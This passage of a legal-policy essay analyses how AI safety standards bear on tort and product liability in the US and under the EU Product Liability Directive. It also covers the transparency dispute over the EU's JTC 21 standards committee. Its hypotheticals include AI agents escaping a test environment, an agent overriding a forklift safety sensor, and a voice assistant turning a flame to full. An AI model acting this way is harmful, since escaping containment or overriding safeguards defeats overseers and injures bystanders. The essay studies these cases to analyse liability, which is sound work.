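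Kierans and colleagues also report that many frontier developers do not appear to have a plan of this kind, which they treat as evidence of widespread negligence. But under the Third Restatement, the lack of such plans makes it harder to show that the recommendation is equivalent to a custom, so a plaintiff would have to prove independently that the plan was a reasonable precaution. Custom may have become easier to show since 2025. Signatories of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice may now develop or release a model only if they find its risks acceptable, so planning for what to do if the risks are unacceptable is closer to normal practice.

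The argument also leaves out causation. In the hypothetical case, a plan to halt development would have made no difference if nobody noticed the agent leaving until the damage was done.

The public promises are the most useful part of the argument for plaintiffs. A jury may think poorly of a developer that publicly calls a precaution essential but does not take it. However, the Third Restatement is cautious about using a company's own rules against it, because the company may have promised more than reasonable care requires. It treats such evidence as more relevant when the plaintiff relied on the promise, as a customer might have. A logistics company that never dealt with the developer did not rely on it. Developers already have reasons to keep their SB 53 frameworks vague, so how often courts admit such evidence could affect how they word them.

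Later in the same article, Kierans and colleagues say that voluntary standards are "not automatically binding" and that courts use them as evidence. This weaker claim is correct. It still matters to developers, since a company can lose a case partly because of a standard that no legislature adopted.

### Product liability and the two main defects

Some product liability claims don't require proof of carelessness. Under section 402A of the Second Restatement, which many states have followed, a commercial seller is liable for a dangerously defective product even if it exercised "all possible care". This theory hardly fits the invented case, because the developer had not sold the agent. It would fit better if the developer had sold the agent to a warehouse to direct its forklifts and a forklift had hit a worker.

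The worker could claim that the agent's design was defective. Under the risk-utility test, jurors ask whether the probability and seriousness of the harm outweighed the burden of making the product safer. The worker might argue that the agent should have asked a person before overriding a forklift's safety sensor. Some states also use a consumer-expectations test. In Pennsylvania's version, a product is defective if its danger is unknowable and unacceptable to the ordinary consumer.

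Alternatively, the worker could claim that the warnings were inadequate, perhaps because the developer knew that the agent misread sensors in poor light and did not tell the warehouse. If a documentation standard called for disclosing known failures and the developer's manual left them out, the worker could offer the standard as evidence to show the jury what a fuller warning would have looked like.

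For a product liability claim, a court must accept that software of this kind is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after long conversations with chatbots. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed. It treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court had decided only whether the claims could go ahead, so its ruling gives no guidance on how much weight an AI standard deserves.

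Fryc cites *Garcia* as a sign that plaintiffs will treat harmful AI as a defective product. But neither Fryc nor Kierans and colleagues cite a decision in which a court weighed NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or any other AI standard, and it is unclear whether any court did so in 2026. For now, predictions about how courts will treat these standards rest on cases about tugs, power lines and scaffolds.

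### The dispute over compliance evidence

Most states let a manufacturer show the jury that its product met industry or government standards, but Pennsylvania does not, at least for design claims under the risk-utility test. In one case there, Michael Sullivan was seriously injured when the platform of a mobile scaffold collapsed under him. He argued that a user could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer wanted its expert to testify that the scaffold complied with federal workplace safety rules and ANSI standards, but the trial judge excluded this evidence.

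During deliberations, the jury asked whether the federal workplace safety agency inspects every product on the market. The judge told the jurors not to consider the agency. When they asked to examine a scaffold, defence counsel covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), Justice Mundy wrote the lead opinion upholding the exclusion of evidence that a scaffold complied with industry standards. She reasoned that strict liability concerns the product's characteristics, whereas compliance concerns the manufacturer's conduct and a standards body's opinion. She would still let a manufacturer present the features that made the product compliant. The scaffold's maker could therefore explain how strong its pins were, but could not say that they met ANSI standards.

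Chief Justice Todd (2023), dissenting in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, argued that compliance with standards can help show whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. She also thought it unfair that plaintiffs in Pennsylvania may use a product's failure to meet a standard as evidence while manufacturers may not use its compliance. Citing an outside group's brief, she counted 46 states that admit compliance with voluntary standards and 44 that admit compliance with mandatory ones, with only Montana sharing Pennsylvania's position.

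The rule may not last even in Pennsylvania. Only three of the six justices joined the lead opinion, and two dissented. The sixth agreed with the result but thought the record was inadequate to resolve the legal issue, according to *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

Todd has the better argument on fairness, since a standard that helps a jury recognise a bad design should also help it recognise a good one. But Mundy's distinction is useful for AI because the best-known AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, mostly concern conduct. In most states the developer could probably show the jury its certificate, but test results and an explanation of the safeguards built into the agent would help its defence more, and it could present those in Pennsylvania too.

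Fryc claims that following widely adopted standards "can prove dispositive in most strict liability cases relating to AI." Legal authorities don't support this claim. Under the Third Restatement's rule on products, even compliance with a safety statute or regulation does not prevent a jury from finding a defect, and compliance with a voluntary standard can hardly do more. For the minority position, Fryc also cites the 2021 appeal ruling in *Sullivan*, which the state supreme court left in place in 2023.

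A jury may find compliance with a standard so persuasive that it decides the case in practice. If "can prove dispositive" means only this, the claim is fair, but it applies to any strong evidence. A company that read the phrase as a promise of protection might spend money on certification when changing the product would have reduced its liability more.

### Punitive damages

Compensatory damages make up for the victim's loss. Punitive damages are added to punish especially bad conduct, such as ignoring a known danger. Courts often regard compliance with industry standards as a sign of good faith, according to Fryc, with exceptions when a company knew that its product was still dangerous.

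In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), an eight-month-old boy died when the front seat of a minivan collapsed backwards onto him in a crash. The carmaker argued that its seats met the federal standard and were similar to its competitors'. The Tennessee Supreme Court still upheld more than $13 million in punitive damages, because the jury had heard evidence that the company knew of the danger and failed to warn customers or fix it.

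*General Motors v. Moseley* (1994) concerned a teenager who died in a pickup truck with fuel tanks mounted outside its frame. The Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a verdict of more than $100 million because the jury had heard improper evidence about other lawsuits. The case is still useful authority because the court accepted that a manufacturer that resisted a safer design to save money can face punitive damages even if it complied with safety standards.

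These cases matter for developers that record near-misses, as the October practices recommend. Suppose the developer's engineers had recorded two earlier attempts by agents to leave the test environment, and managers had rejected the gateway to save $500,000. The records that show compliance with one practice would also show that managers knew of the danger. A developer can avoid this problem by acting on what it records. But if companies expect juries to see every candid report, some will write fewer, and safety will suffer.

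### When a federal standard displaces state claims

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, including tort law. Congress can displace state claims expressly, or a court can find that a claim would obstruct a federal policy. Preemption can protect a developer far more than evidence of compliance can, because a preempted claim never reaches the jury.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 car claimed that it should have had an airbag. Federal rules required carmakers to fit airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of their cars, and deliberately left them a choice of devices. The US Supreme Court held 5–4 that the claim conflicted with the federal rules, because a state duty to fit airbags would have prevented the mix of devices and gradual introduction that the regulator wanted.

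The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). A woman died after falling from a motorboat and being struck by its propeller, and her husband argued that the engine should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it. The Court unanimously let the claim proceed because the Coast Guard's decision did not amount to a policy barring anyone else from requiring guards.

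Current federal guidance on frontier AI looks much more like the second case. NIST's framework and the October practices are voluntary, as is submitting models for testing under Executive Order 14409. A jury could therefore find a developer negligent for omitting a gateway without contradicting any of this guidance. A developer would also gain little by arguing that federal officials had tested its model and raised no objection.

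Binding federal rules could change this. If a regulator deliberately let developers choose among several ways of containing agents, to learn which worked best, a developer might rely on *Geier* to defeat a claim that it should have chosen a different one. That risk would depend on the statute's wording. ARI's plan would rule out immunity for compliance, but a general clause preserving lawsuits may not be enough, since the statute in *Geier* had one and the claim against Honda still failed. A law meant to preserve negligence claims should therefore state that its standards are only minimums.

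### Suing the standards body

An injured person may also blame whoever wrote an inadequate standard. William Snyder contracted HIV from blood he received during heart surgery in 1984, before a direct test for the virus was available. Some experts had urged blood banks to use an indirect test that would have identified many infected donors. The American Association of Blood Banks, whose standards much of the industry followed, did not recommend it.

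In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict that found the association negligent and 30% responsible. The court held that the association owed a duty of care to patients it had no direct dealings with, largely because it had encouraged blood banks and regulators to rely on its standards, and they did. Other courts have reached mixed results. In suits over diving accidents, for example, they have disagreed on whether a swimming-pool trade association owed a duty to people who used pools built to its standards.

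The *Snyder* reasoning fits some AI standards bodies better than others. A foundation that wrote the containment standard used by all five leading developers, certified their compliance and assured the public that certified agents were safe would resemble the blood banks' association. ISO publishes general procedures and does not certify companies itself, so its influence over a particular safeguard would be harder to prove. NIST is part of the federal government, which keeps its immunity from lawsuits over discretionary policy decisions. That immunity would probably cover NIST's choice of what to recommend.

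Liability gives standards bodies a reason to listen to warnings and revise weak standards quickly, but it could also make them less willing to set limits. If a body declares a one-in-10,000 failure rate acceptable and an accident follows, a plaintiff can argue that the rate was too high. If the body only tells each developer to choose a suitable rate, the plaintiff has much less to criticise. A rule that made standards bodies liable for inadequate limits, but not for unreasonably omitting them, would therefore encourage standards that leave limits to developers, as most AI standards already do.

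## Standards under the EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and partly settles how much a standard proves about its safety. American courts are still working out both questions. Under the directive, manufacturers of defective products must pay for certain kinds of harm even if they were not careless. Breaking a mandatory safety rule makes it easier to win a case against a manufacturer. Following a voluntary standard gives the manufacturer some evidence in its favour, but no immunity.

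### Software, dates and national laws

The recitals in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treat AI providers as manufacturers and cover software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book. It is unclear whether they apply when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, because the company could call the answer information and the patient could call it a software malfunction.

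The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the old directive of 1985 continues to apply to earlier products. The original text said "after 9 December", which, read literally, left products launched on 9 December under neither directive. A correction of 7 May 2026 changed the date. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

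Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of the Lithuanian act. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), so at least four of the 27 states have finished. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

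These delays matter because an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Courts in countries that are late to implement the directive must interpret existing law in line with it where they can, but they may not be able to create a presumption or a duty to disclose evidence.

### When a product is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks either the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, whether the product can keep learning, and "relevant product safety requirements". The articles do not mention harmonised standards, so a standard matters only as evidence of what the law requires or what the public may expect.

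Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) divides the AI Act's duties into those that concern the product itself, such as accuracy and cybersecurity, and those that concern how the company works, such as risk management and documentation. Freshfields doubts that breaching a duty of the second kind makes a product defective, because the product may still be safe. But it later gives a missing risk-management system as an example of a breach that can lead a court to presume a defect. The directive doesn't settle the question, which matters for EN 18286 because a quality management system concerns how the company works.

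### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents from its records. Claimants would probably ask for the test reports and incident logs that a company keeps to meet a standard. A&O Shearman reports that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, although third parties may withhold their own trade secrets.

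If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect. Article 10 adds three other situations in which it does so:

- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.
- Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

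A court can also presume the causal link on the third ground, and the recitals give the difficulty of explaining an AI system's inner workings as an example. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and according to the recitals, lawmakers wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof. Freshfields therefore goes slightly too far in calling this a de facto reversal. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

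### The two defences closest to standards

The first defence in Article 11 applies if a product's defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. According to the recitals, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. If a law required gas cookers to relight automatically after a power cut, and relighting caused an explosion, the manufacturer would have a defence. If only a voluntary standard recommended relighting, the manufacturer could have complied with the law in another way, so the defence should fail.

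The second defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the company knew. Following a standard is weak evidence that a defect was undiscoverable, because standards take years to write. If a university published a test that reveals the defect six months before the product's release, the defence would probably fail even if no standard included that test. The Code of Practice requires methods at the forefront of research, which is closer to the defence's threshold.

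The relevant period also continues as long as the manufacturer controls the product, and being able to update it counts as control. A frontier developer that runs its model on its own servers can't rely only on what researchers knew at launch.

The defence also covers only defects that nobody could discover, so a known defect does not qualify even if nobody can fix it. Developers already know, for example, that their models sometimes state falsehoods confidently. A developer could still argue that it had no way to find a particular defect, and Eversheds Sutherland describes the test as specific to the product and defect. Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions. Finland does so, while Germany mostly keeps it.

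### Why compliance protects less than a breach hurts

| What the company did | Effect on the injured person's claim |
|---|---|
| Broke a mandatory safety requirement | The court presumes a defect if the requirement was meant to protect against that risk |
| Met all mandatory safety requirements | Evidence of safety, but the product may still be less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| Departed from a voluntary standard | No presumption of defect, but possibly evidence of one |
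| Followed a cited harmonised standard | Evidence of safety, and probably a harder task for a claimant who alleges a breach of the AI Act |

The AI Act's presumption of conformity concerns whether a company meets the Act, which is mainly a question for regulators. A court hearing an injury claim also has to ask what safety the public may expect. Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI and Digital Health Products* therefore says compliance with the Act will "weigh in the balance". The 2016 *James Elliott* judgment supports this by analogy. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a similar presumption for construction products did not bind a national court deciding whether goods were of adequate quality under a sales contract.

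The presumption of conformity can still affect injured people's claims. A claimant who wants the court to presume a defect because the company broke the AI Act must first show the breach. The company could answer that it followed a cited standard and is therefore presumed to comply with the Act. Nothing in the Product Liability Directive prevents that argument, and if a court accepted it, the claimant would have to prove the defect in another way.

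*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that if a system complies with harmonised standards, establishing liability will become "much more difficult, if not impossible", because courts must take product safety requirements into account and the law excludes liability for defects caused by mandatory rules. The paper discusses the proposed directive, but the final one contains similar provisions. It is fair to say that compliance makes liability more difficult to establish, since a judge may be reluctant to call a product defective when it meets an official standard. But liability does not become impossible to establish, because the claimant can still rely on public expectations, an obvious malfunction or the rule on complexity, and the defence covers only defects that the legal requirements themselves caused.

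The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties weakens claims for now. Breaking the Act's safety duties can trigger a presumption of defect, as Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* explains, but a company cannot break the high-risk duties before they apply. Until then, claimants will depend more on other safety laws, such as the General Product Safety Regulation for consumer goods. Following European standards gives a presumption of conformity under that regulation too. Reed Smith expects documented compliance to influence what safety people may expect, while gaps in compliance could contribute to a presumption of defect.

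### A gas cooker with an AI assistant

In a hypothetical case set in 2029, a woman in Germany buys a gas cooker with a voice assistant that can control the flame. The manufacturer built the assistant on a frontier developer's general-purpose model, which runs in the cloud. She asks it to keep a pan of oil warm, and it turns the flame to full. The oil catches fire, causing €50,000 in medical costs and lost wages and €30,000 in damage to her kitchen. Assume that the assistant is a high-risk system under the AI Act, that the manufacturer followed EN 18286, and that the developer signed the Code of Practice.

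She can sue the cooker's manufacturer for the full €80,000. She can also sue the developer if the model was defective and made the cooker defective, since software and connected digital services can count as components. If both are liable, she can collect the whole sum from either. If the developer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU may be liable as well. The shop is liable only if she cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

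Compliance with EN 18286 supports the manufacturer's claim that it had procedures for testing, supplier checks and incident reports. It does not show that the assistant controls a flame safely, and careful procedures are no defence to liability without fault. The records could even help the woman. If the manufacturer had logged three similar flare-ups during testing, she could ask for that log and use it to show that the defect was discoverable.

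Signing the Code shows only that the developer promised to follow it. Even full adherence to the safety chapter would prove very little about safety with hot oil, because the chapter concerns large-scale risks. The woman would likewise gain little by proving that the developer had broken its systemic-risk duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, because those duties are not meant to protect against kitchen fires.

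Her best argument is that the cooker obviously malfunctioned. If the court agrees, it presumes a defect, and since burns are a typical result of excessive heat, it also presumes that the defect caused her burns. The manufacturer would then have to rebut these presumptions or prove a defence. The developer could avoid liability by showing that the cooker's design or the manufacturer's instructions caused the defect, for example if the manufacturer had removed a limit on the flame.

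If the manufacturer pays the €80,000, it can try to recover some or all of it from the developer under national law. If the developer is a small software company, the manufacturer can agree in advance to waive this claim. The directive doesn't make clear whether a frontier developer could use its bargaining power to obtain the same waiver. If the manufacturer had used a free, open-source model that a university released outside any commercial activity, neither the manufacturer nor the woman would have a claim against the university under the directive.

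The applicable rules also depend on the product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that AI built into machinery now falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act's full high-risk duties. A user injured by a robot lawnmower would therefore look to the Machinery Regulation for a mandatory requirement that the manufacturer had broken.

The Code would matter more if criminals used the same model to poison a town's water. Residents could claim for their injuries even if they had never used the model, and the criminals' role would not reduce the developer's liability for a defect. The harm would also be of the kind Article 55 is meant to prevent. But the court would still have to treat the article's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk as product safety requirements, and Freshfields' doubts about process duties apply to many of them.

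### Losses left to national fault law

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, although an insurer that has compensated one can take over the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the fire spread to a restaurant next door, the company that owns the restaurant could not claim under the directive for damage to its kitchen or for lost bookings.

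Purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not create liability under the directive on their own. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool therefore has no claim under the directive, even though discrimination is one of the main harms that the AI Act's high-risk rules address. Neither does a company that loses millions in a cyberattack by an AI agent. Harm from a model still being tested by its developer may also fall outside the directive, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

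Such victims can still use national law, contracts or other EU rules. But under national fault law, they usually have to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss. The Maltese firm Ganado Advocates writes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) that proving an AI system malfunctioned and identifying who is responsible require complex, case-by-case analysis.

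### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive to help with these fault-based claims. According to IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software*, it was meant to work alongside the Product Liability Directive and harmonise parts of national fault law for AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, after concluding that there was "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states.

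The proposal would have given standards a larger role in fault cases. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) expected fault to lie mainly in human conduct that violated the AI Act or harmonised standards. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to disclose logs, risk assessments and other documentation to claimants. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* adds that non-compliance would have led courts to presume a causal link.

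Suppose the hiring tool's provider had failed to test for age bias, and the tool rejected a 58-year-old applicant. Under the proposal, the applicant could have asked for the test records, used the missing test to show fault, and relied on a presumption that this fault caused the tool's output. Without the proposal, access to the records and proof of causation depend on national law and any other EU rules that apply, so an applicant with a good case in one member state may lose the same case in another for lack of evidence.

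## The dispute over who writes European AI standards and who may read them

When someone injured in a cooker fire sues, the court may have to decide how much a harmonised standard proves about the cooker. The claimant can buy the standard but cannot find out which companies employed its drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, objects to this secrecy. It also claims that large technology companies have too many seats on JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts the AI standards.

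### A count of 143 experts

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that corporations are writing the rules for their own AI products behind closed doors. The group's shorter article on the study, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), also objects to using harmonised standards for rules on fundamental rights and fairness. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that handing public policymaking on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic".

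According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a news summary of the study, 55% of 143 JTC 21 members represented companies or consultancies. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society, which leaves about a fifth in other categories.

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, so the group had to rely on its own sample. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, puts JTC 21 at more than 300 experts. If the committee was already that large when the group counted, the sample covered less than half of it. About 79 of the 143 people in the sample worked for companies or consultancies. In a committee of 300, the true share would be 26% if nobody outside the sample did and 79% if everybody did. Neither extreme is likely, but the estimate depends heavily on how the group found its 143 people.

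However, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that a later survey found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A JTC 21 task group sent the experts the questionnaire in March 2025, asking about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent.

Both counts could be right, because they may classify self-employed consultants differently. On a hypothetical committee of 100 with 35 company employees, 20 self-employed consultants and 45 people from universities, authorities and civil society, Corporate Europe Observatory would count 55% as corporate or consultancy. If the consultants called themselves independent in the survey, it would show 65% from outside industry. A consultant's independence depends on their clients, so the group wants consultants to name them. The Commission doesn't give a response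 rate for the survey, and outsiders cannot check the results because they are on an internal CEN-CENELEC platform.

### Seats, grants and time

A count of members is also a poor measure of influence, since a person who attends every drafting session counts the same as one who only reads the emails. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in standards work. All four follow JTC 21, and the Commission's reply describes what they do there and what the EU pays them in an average year. The grants cover all their standards work, including work on toys and batteries as well as AI.

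| Organisation | Role in JTC 21 | Average yearly EU grants |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (small firms) | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC (consumers) | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS (environment) | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussions | €833,000 |
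| ETUC (trade unions) | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and is active in several working groups | €366,000 |

Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that Big Tech runs the committee needs some correction. A working group led by the small firms' organisation wrote EN 18286, the quality management standard, and civil society groups, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also take an active part. However, small firms may want light requirements as much as large ones do.

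A Commission evaluation found that EU grants mostly offset the four organisations' costs, but the organisations still struggle with long procedures and a shortage of people who know standards work. ITU reports that civil society groups lack the money and time to take part in AI standards work, while Big Tech staff attend "up to 80 hours a week". That figure is hard to believe for one person, but a large company could reach it by sending several. The imbalance is plausible, because a company with a standards department can keep people in a working group for years. Working groups draft until their experts agree, so those who can stay longest have an advantage.

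### The two judgments behind the complaint

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued a supplier of crushed rock after minerals in the rock swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the European standard for such materials, even though a private organisation had written it. The Court of Justice said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The Court pointed to the Commission's control over the process, including the Commission's duty to monitor the work and check the final draft.

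In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled on a request by two non-profit organisations for copies of several harmonised standards, mainly on toys. The Commission had refused the request in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards were part of EU law and people must be able to read the law.

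Corporate Europe Observatory extends this reasoning, arguing that if the finished standard is law, the drafting must be as open as lawmaking is expected to be. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents. It also wants rules on balanced membership like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission. Neither judgment extends to drafting, since both concerned finished standards.

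### The Commission's answer

In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group. It complained to the European Ombudsman in July, and in August the Commission answered that its digital department held no such documents. The Ombudsman opened the inquiry in September with *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

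In its reply of February 2026, the Commission says that CEN and CENELEC decide the technical content of standards because standardisation is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It says it monitors the work and assesses the result, but may not rewrite the substance if the procedure follows EU law and the text matches the legal requirements. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce. It now complains that critics quote this denial without adding that it can refuse to endorse a standard.

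The monitoring is fairly extensive. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months, and their reports must cover how they have involved small firms and civil society.

The Commission says that the committee's online platform doesn't list experts' affiliations, only which national standards body appointed each of them. This is a good answer to a request for documents, because the Commission can't hand over a list it doesn't have. But the Commission could ask CEN and CENELEC to collect the information, so its answer does little to address the wider complaint.

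The Commission's answer on minutes is weaker. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that its digital department does not receive them "directly", yet several officials can open JTC 21's folders on the platform. It is at least arguable that a document officials can read on someone else's platform counts as one the Commission holds. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to review its refusal, the normal first step towards testing this in court, but never did.

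The Commission also argues that *Public.Resource.Org* does not help the group. A standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law. The Commission must refuse access to documents if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It believes releasing preparatory material would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

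The argument that confidentiality protects sales of standards is strongest for drafts, because a company with a free late draft might not buy the finished standard. It hardly applies to a list of participants' employers, because nobody would buy one. CEN-CENELEC's separate reason for keeping affiliations private is its code of conduct, which tells participants not to reveal who said what, or whom the speaker works for, without consent. An engineer may be more willing to admit that a safety test is easy to cheat if the remark won't appear in the press under the company's name. But a list of members and their employers would not reveal what anyone had said.

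In October 2026, the Official Journal published the reference to EN 18286 that Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes. By the Commission's reasoning, this made the standard part of EU law. The public now has a strong claim to read the standard, but its claim to the minutes that would explain why the drafters chose the wording is less clear.

The Commission rejects applying the rules for its expert groups to JTC 21 because those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. This requirement would exclude employees of AI providers and lose their technical knowledge. The objection is sound against copying the rules in full, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, because a company's engineer could name their employer and stay on the committee.

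Outsiders have some ways to follow the work. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports on current projects and had about 500 subscribers when CEN-CENELEC answered the Ombudsman. The public enquiry matters more because it lets critics challenge the text itself, but it comes after the drafters have made most of their choices.

### What the Ombudsman asked for

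Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, accepted part of the Commission's case. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she wrote that the Commission's reply had clarified how it monitors the work and tries to make it inclusive, but she considered the questions about transparency unresolved. She also pointed out that the Court had taken no position on access to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. Both the Commission and Corporate Europe Observatory therefore read too much into the judgment, the Commission by saying that it ruled out any overriding public interest in such documents, and Corporate Europe Observatory by treating it as settling the matter in its own favour.

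On 27 November Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She addressed the Commission because her office can investigate EU institutions but not private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. Her request still concerns how those organisations work, so she did not accept that their procedures are purely an internal matter.

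The request does not bind the Commission, because the Ombudsman can criticise an institution publicly and report to the European Parliament but cannot order it to act. In an earlier inquiry into slow decisions on dangerous chemicals, the Commission never carried out the recommendations, and her office could only close the case with a finding of maladministration, according to The Brussels Times' *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays*. The Commission did make improvements in other cases, including one on conflicts of interest linked to staff travel.

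When the standardisation request expires in February 2027, the Commission could extend it and add a requirement that CEN and CENELEC publish how many experts come from each type of organisation. The two bodies may refuse a request, but they would then give up writing standards that carry a presumption of conformity.

### The proposal of October 2026

The Commission had proposed a broader reform seven weeks before Anjinho's request. Its revision of the standardisation regulation would shorten the average procedure to four years and change who can read and write standards. The table compares the main elements, as listed by The Brussels Times, with the complaints.

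| Complaint | What the Commission proposes | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| People have to pay to read standards that are part of EU law | Free access through dedicated repositories | Access to drafts and minutes |
| Outsiders cannot see who drafts them | New transparency and accountability requirements | Whether experts and consultants have to disclose employers and clients |
| Companies dominate the committees | Stronger duties to involve small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities | Who pays for their time |
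| Standards arrive too late | Clearer deadlines, use of interim results, and clearer rules on common specifications | What happens when experts still disagree at the deadline |

Free access is the clearest gain for critics, although it mostly puts the 2024 judgment into legislation. The duties on participation could matter more, but a duty to invite consumer groups achieves little if they can't afford to send anyone. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, had asked for enough public funding to take part fully, a right to chair technical committees, and free access to the work for further civil society groups named in each request.

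Standards bodies have good financial reasons to resist free access, because CEN and CENELEC distribute their standards through national members, which would lose income from selling them. The Commission acknowledged a related problem when it told the Ombudsman that publishing what the groups produce would require assessing the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. If national bodies replaced the lost income by charging experts more to take part, a trade union might no longer be able to afford to help write a standard, even though it could read it for free. Public funding would avoid this, but taxpayers would pay for it.

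When JTC 21 adopts a text from ISO and IEC, free access could reduce sales outside Europe too, because the free European copy would compete with the international version sold elsewhere. ISO and IEC might then become less willing to share their texts. EN 18286 poses less of a problem because it was written in Europe.

The proposal would also reduce the standards bodies' control over the work. Having the Commission issue its own common specifications in place of a standard would answer Vranken's objection to delegating public policy, but national bodies would lose their vote on the text. The Commission would allow wider use of outside specifications under defined conditions, and let other standards organisations contribute when the need is urgent or highly specialised.

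That last change could worsen the problem Corporate Europe Observatory complains about most. Frontier AI is both urgent and specialised, and a candidate might be a body like the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found. An industry foundation may be quicker than JTC 21, but it has no duty to involve trade unions or consumer groups unless the conditions for using its texts require it.

Tighter deadlines have a similar drawback. ECOS's *European standards* (2025), written before the proposal, asked for deadlines based on regulatory needs, with no negotiation over extensions. But if a working group has six months instead of eighteen, a volunteer who can give one day a month has only six days to influence the text, while a company can assign more staff.

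### Whether company experts bias the standards

The Commission defends industry's role in writing the standards by arguing that turning a legal duty into a technical requirement takes specialised knowledge, and that companies are the standards' main users. Without company engineers, a committee could easily demand logs that no system can produce or a test that measures the wrong thing.

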